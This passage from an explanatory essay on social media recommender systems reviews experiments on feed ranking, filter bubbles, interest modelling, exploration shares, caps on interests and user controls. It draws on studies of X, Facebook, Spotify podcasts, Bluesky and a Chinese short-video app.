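| Gauthier: ranking switched on | 7 weeks | More conservative | No change |
| Gauthier: ranking switched off | 7 weeks | No change | No change |
| Meta, 2020: chronological feed, or fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | No change | No change |

The longest experiments found no effect, while a seven-day experiment found one. What researchers changed, and what people were used to beforehand, seem to matter more than how long the experiment lasted. Short-term effects also can't be multiplied to estimate long-term ones. If removing hostile posts added 2.1 points of warmth every week, a person who began at 0 would reach 100 in less than a year. But even three months is a small part of the time many people have spent on these platforms, and none of these experiments followed people from the day they joined.

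Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between the platforms. Politics took up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, but 47% of the chronological feeds and 50% of the ranked ones that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. The studies classified posts differently and the X feeds came from volunteers, but Piccardi and colleagues found an average of 17% among the X users they screened, still more than twice the Facebook figure. Ranking also reduced political content on Facebook and increased it on X. Finding no effect on Facebook in 2020 therefore doesn't contradict finding one on X three years later.

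### A slanted feed or a personalised bubble?

A feed can be slanted without creating personalised bubbles. If a video app showed everyone more videos accusing watchmakers of overcharging, whatever they had watched before, it would slant everyone's feed in the same direction. If it showed the accusations only to people who already believed them, and showed everyone else videos defending the watchmakers, it would create bubbles by making people's feeds more different from each other.

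X's ranked feed appeared to have a political slant in 2023. The table shows the conservative share of political posts in people's feeds, according to Gauthier and colleagues.

| Users | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Difference | 47.0 points | 44.9 points |

Ranking showed both groups a larger share of conservative posts and brought their feeds slightly closer together. If it had mainly been creating filter bubbles, it would have shown Democrats a smaller share of conservative posts. Ranking did produce some of the personalisation Pariser described, by giving a stronger boost to political activists from the user's own side. But most of the difference between the two groups' feeds was already present in the chronological feed.

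The opinion changes also went in one direction and seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views seem to have changed little, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the pattern is real, a slanted feed can move the two sides' opinions further apart even while their feeds become more alike, because only one side finds the extra posts persuasive.

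The extra conservative posts may not be the only cause of the shift in opinions, because switching ranking on also changed whose posts people saw. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the feed to 11%, while posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. People's opinions might have shifted partly because they saw less professional reporting. The source of the slant is also unclear. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects can depend on a platform's owner, but they also cite research showing that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

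The experiments most relevant to the filter-bubble claim changed the share of like-minded material in people's videos (Liu and colleagues), news articles (Ludwig and colleagues) or Facebook feeds (Nyhan and colleagues). They found small effects on opinions or none. Clearer effects came from X, where ranking favoured one side for everybody, and from posts that attacked political opponents. A feed can influence people politically in either of these ways without showing them mainly views they already hold.

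A cleaner test of the bubble would start with people who are new to a platform. Researchers would give two groups feeds with the same overall political balance and the same amount of hostility, but match the posts to each person's politics in only one group. They would need to run the experiment long enough for people's choices of whom to follow to build up.

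## Whether better interest models would widen or narrow feeds

Most experiments on filter bubbles have matched posts to people by party or political leaning. A feed that modelled underlying interests could match them far more exactly. Optimists expect this to widen feeds, because a system that has learned that the restoration viewer likes patient repair can offer clocks, boats and furniture instead of one watch after another. Pessimists expect a tighter bubble, because a system that can predict what appeals to someone can find it in every topic, including those where the person would otherwise have met something unfamiliar.

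Both can be right, because the outcome depends on what the interest is.

### A craft and a grievance

A second viewer might follow the quarrels about watch prices because they confirm a belief that big companies cheat ordinary people. A topic model detects only that this viewer responds to posts about watch prices, so it supplies more of them. It can't distinguish accusations from rebuttals, so half of those posts defend the companies. A model of the underlying interest supplies posts that express the same grievance about food, hospital bills and football tickets, and it leaves out nearly everything that takes the companies' side.

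The invented figures below use the entropy formula from the discussion of topic variety, applied once to topics and once to the two viewpoints.

| Aggrieved viewer's feed | Posts accusing companies | Effective topics | Effective viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model: watch prices only | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Interest model: four topics in equal shares | 95% | 4 | 1.2 |

The feed has become four times as varied by topic, but it now shows almost entirely one viewpoint instead of two. Crude labels had let in opposing posts by accident, and the better model stopped this.

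The restoration viewer's feed would gain the same variety of topics without this loss, because a taste for repair isn't a claim about the world. But a hundred accusations from four industries look like independent evidence for one conclusion, even though the feed chose them because they supported it.

Political interests don't always narrow a feed the way the grievance does. Someone may read about politics because they enjoy a careful argument, and a model that detected this could show them good arguments from both parties. An interest in a craft can also narrow a feed, if the model infers that the restoration viewer wants only silent videos of one person's hands.

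Researchers don't seem to have compared a topic model with a model of underlying interests directly, but several experiments test parts of the argument.

### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

The pessimists can cite *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), which analysed a two-week experiment from 2019 on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries. None of them had played a podcast on the service before. All of them saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. Users in one group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their own gender, age band and country. Users in the other group saw podcasts that a neural network picked for them based on their music listening and demographic details.

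Personalised recommendations raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual listening became narrower, with the entropy of the categories they heard falling by 11.51%. Listeners also became less alike, as a measure of how far each person's mix of categories differed from the average mix rose by 5.96%.

Including people who played nothing reverses the first of these results. They count as having zero entropy, and personalisation increased the number of people who tried a podcast by 36.33%, so average entropy across all users rose by 21.16%. Even a single category adds to what someone hears if they would otherwise have played nothing. But Holtz and colleagues also estimated that entropy fell among people who would have listened under either system, by about as much as in the comparison of listeners. The narrowing therefore wasn't just a result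 of new listeners joining.

A weakness of the measure is that it depends partly on how many tags each show has. Spotify had 13 podcast categories and divided each stream equally among a show's tags. Someone who played one show tagged as comedy, education, family and stories would score higher than someone who played five shows tagged only as comedy. Holtz and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the fall came from personalised recommendations having fewer tags.

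The result is still a reason to doubt that better interest models would widen feeds. A model that predicts podcasts from music has to find something that carries over between the two, yet it led people to fewer categories. But it was compared with a list of popular shows, which probably spans several categories anyway. An interest model that replaced a feed full of watches would be replacing something much less varied.

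The effects also shrank quickly or disappeared after the test, so two weeks of narrower recommendations didn't noticeably change what people wanted to hear. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar with nearly the opposite outcome. In that experiment, recommendations left the variety of each person's choices unchanged or slightly higher and made different people's choices more alike. Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms, the settings and the ways of measuring diversity.

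### Choosing arguments that one side likes

Podcast categories can't show what happens when the shared appeal is political. The closest evidence is an experiment by Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, which also appeared at the CHI conference in 2026. About 500 Americans first voted short arguments about six questions up or down, or passed on them. About 1,000 others then gave their beliefs on each question, read three of the arguments and answered again. The researchers varied the rule that selected the three arguments.

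| Rule | Arguments it selected |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes, up and down together |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side passed on |

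People shown personalised arguments gave them more upvotes and higher ratings for insight than people under any other rule gave theirs. But they also ended up further from agreement, and with less accurate beliefs, than any other group. The researchers measured accuracy on three forecasts they could check later, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. A platform that chose among these rules by asking people about the quality of the posts would have picked the one that did the most harm to their beliefs.

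The rules designed to do better had mixed success. Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each condition and compared them. Bridging produced more agreement than personalised engagement in 65% of these comparisons, but it beat random selection in only 35%. The intelligence-based rule improved individual accuracy more than personalised engagement did in 72% of comparisons, but it beat plain engagement in only 25%, even though readers found the plain engagement posts the least civil. There were three questions of each kind, and results differed greatly between questions, so a new set of questions could easily change the order of the rules.

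This partly supports the pessimists' account of the aggrieved viewer. The personalised rule used only whether a reader was liberal or conservative, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more exact model would do more damage. Participants also read three arguments on a question and then answered it again, which is unlike scrolling. In the larger experiments on real and imitation platforms, more like-minded material had little or no effect on opinions.

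### Letting people correct the model

One response is to show people what the system has inferred about them and let them change it. Harambam and colleagues (2019) argue that this control encourages people to explore beyond their known interests and so reduces the blind spots that algorithms create.

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, put the idea to the test with political news. Each of 102 Americans voted on 30 articles in about an hour. Half could only vote articles up or down. The others also had two sliders for each of 11 topics. One showed how liberal or conservative their recommended articles on that topic were, the other showed how much of the feed the topic took up, and people could move both. The settings counted for more than the votes:

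score = 0.4 × chance of an upvote + 0.6 × (match with topic interests + match with political stances) / 2

People used the sliders to make their recommendations more partisan in some cases and less in others. The researchers scored how partisan the recommended articles were from 0 to 2. When the articles were moderately or very partisan to begin with, people with sliders reduced the score by about 0.4, while people without them changed it much less. When the articles were mildest, people with sliders raised the score by 0.15, while those without them lowered it by 0.12. Each comparison has only about 17 people per group, and none of the differences between the groups is significant at the stricter threshold Liu and colleagues set to account for running several tests.

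Political variety fell by almost the same amount whether people had sliders or not, by 0.17 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moderating a feed and widening it are different things, as these three invented feeds show:

| Feed | Average stance (−2 to +2) | Partisanship (0 to 2) | Variety (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All centrist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half strongly liberal, half strongly conservative | 0 | 2 | 0.43 |
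| Equal shares of all five stances | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

The slider set an average, so someone who moved it to the centre could get any of these feeds. Users could not ask for both sides of the argument about taxes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a control that would allow such a request, though it would make an already complicated screen harder to use.

The evidence on awareness is more mixed than the study's summary suggests. People with sliders agreed more strongly that they had learned how news recommenders work, but both groups were about equally confident that they had seen politically diverse articles. The clearest change came among people without sliders, whose confidence dropped substantially when the researchers showed them a chart of the articles they had received. A platform could offer such a chart without any controls. People with sliders also reported enjoying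 the system less.

A slider can't express an interest in patient repair, but a written description might. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), a system from Princeton for the social network Bluesky, builds a feed from a user's written description of what they want to see. A language model turns the description into lists of sources and of things to include or limit, which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against these preferences and drops those that score 0. The system ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user chooses. The user's own likes and replies have no direct effect on the feed. One participant found this freeing, because a reply no longer counted as a request for more similar posts.

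Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Many of them wanted wider feeds. Twenty of the feeds covered two or more topics, and participants described finding accounts and newspapers they would never have come across otherwise. Fifteen feeds included instructions to exclude something, often politics or outrage. The same feed can add new sources on some subjects and exclude another subject entirely.

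Some participants felt uneasy writing the instructions down. One wanted to see less about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when others had to live through it. Another said that people create echo chambers through their behaviour anyway, but that it "just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". An engagement feed could have excluded the same posts without anyone noticing.

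All but one of the participants were academics, and the only evidence that their feeds widened is their own accounts, since nobody measured whether the feeds were more varied than before. Several also struggled to put their tastes into words, including one who tried to describe a feed that would suit their sense of humour. This suggests that written instructions will work better for topics than for the underlying interests.

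### An exploration share

If many people can't describe an interest, the system has to look for it by showing them posts outside its best guesses. In the earlier calculation with watches and cookware, reserving a share of the feed for such posts was enough to stop the narrowing. When the system models underlying interests, the designer also has to decide what makes a post different. For the aggrieved viewer, posts on new topics would still contain accusations, only new ones. The system has to detect the grievance before it can offer that viewer something else, so a better interest model helps widen the feed in this case.

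The earlier calculation also showed that a feed can explore without losing many clicks, but the larger difficulty is the time it takes. If a tenth of a 50-post daily feed is used for exploration, showing five posts on each of the days, it would take 40 days to show ten posts on each of 20 broad topics, and 400 days to do the same for 200 underlying interests. A language model can shorten the search by suggesting likely interests to explore, as Google's does, but its suggestions will tend towards interests that people typically combine.

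Exploration can also have unintended effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. Between one and five in the morning, the app raised these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one. About 18% of this group received a video, compared with 2% of the others.

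Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected few responses that could correct the mistake. The reminders prompted those responses, and the system then recommended more celebrity entertainment. Some of the lasting increase might be habit, since a week of late nights can lead to more of them, but habit alone wouldn't explain why the recommendations changed.

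An optimist would say exploration worked as it should, because the system found an interest it had missed. The finding also fits the worry that exploration gives a feed its next subject to concentrate on. A feed has a limited number of places, so more celebrity videos mean fewer of something else, and the people who stayed up later may not have been glad that the system found this interest. Platforms that reserve a share of the feed for exploration should therefore also check what the system does after it finds a new interest. A test that ended with the campaign would have missed those later effects.

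Choosing some posts at random avoids having to guess what a person might like. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* reports a series of experiments in which people's beliefs moved towards the views they repeatedly saw. Adding randomness to the recommendations weakened this effect and left people more open to differing views. But a random post is less likely to interest anybody than one the system has picked.

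### A limit on each interest

A feed can also cap how many posts serve the same interest, however well they are likely to do. A cap on topics wouldn't restrain an interest model, because it could fill 50 places with ten repair videos from each of five topics. A cap on the interest would, and it could cost the restoration viewer a good deal. Suppose they like 20% of repair videos and 8% of everything else:

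| Repair videos allowed in 50 posts | Expected likes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10 |
| 25 | 7 |
| 10 | 5.2 |

The strictest cap removes almost half the likes. The real loss would be smaller if the fiftieth repair video bored the viewer, and boredom is one reason to have a cap. Instagram's CLEAR already caps declared interests, though it does so to keep them from flooding the feed, not to bring in other views.

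The same cap would reduce the number of accusations the aggrieved viewer sees, but the platform would then have to decide what to show instead. If it chose posts from the other side by engagement, it may well pick the most infuriating ones. Bridging would favour posts that people on both sides value. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, examined 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging could raise the quality of the sources near the top, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. The aggrieved viewer might end up with a calmer feed that hardly mentions prices.

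### Who sets them

The main objection to exploration and caps is that they override what people asked for. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022) complain in *User-controllable Recommendation Against Filter Bubbles* that methods for adding diversity typically sacrifice accuracy and leave people to accept the result passively. If the restoration viewer has typed that they want only repair videos, a platform that replaces 40 of every 50 is overriding a clear request.

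The objection is much weaker when the user made no request. The restoration viewer who watched two videos didn't ask for a feed of only restoration videos, and the aggrieved viewer never asked the system to remove the companies' replies. The system inferred both preferences, and an exploratory post tests whether it was right. It seems reasonable for a feed to explore where people haven't stated a preference, avoid whatever they have excluded, and show them how much of the feed is reserved for exploration so that they can change that share or set it to zero.

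Leaving the settings to users also has a drawback, because most people won't change them and will get the default feed. In an experiment with 248 people, Moeller, Löecherbach and colleagues found that explicit controls made users of a news recommender feel more in control but no more satisfied, and that people seldom used them. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while leaving its ordinary ranking unchanged. The slider study suggests that people who do use the controls may not want variety.

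Platforms choose the default, and their incentives are mixed. Spotify could see a 28.90% rise in streams within two weeks, while any reward for variety is slower and less certain. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier Spotify research in which people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave, but that was a correlation, and keen listeners may simply listen more widely. A platform also can't ignore accuracy. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), Lorenz-Spreen says an algorithm for better discussions has little value if people leave the platform.

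The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that Burton and his colleagues suggest regulation may be necessary if platforms hesitate for commercial reasons. A regulator could require platforms to disclose the exploration share and let people adjust it. Setting limits on particular interests would be riskier, because somebody would have to decide which interests count as grievances. The watch companies may be overcharging, and a cap on accusations would hide true accusations as well as false ones.
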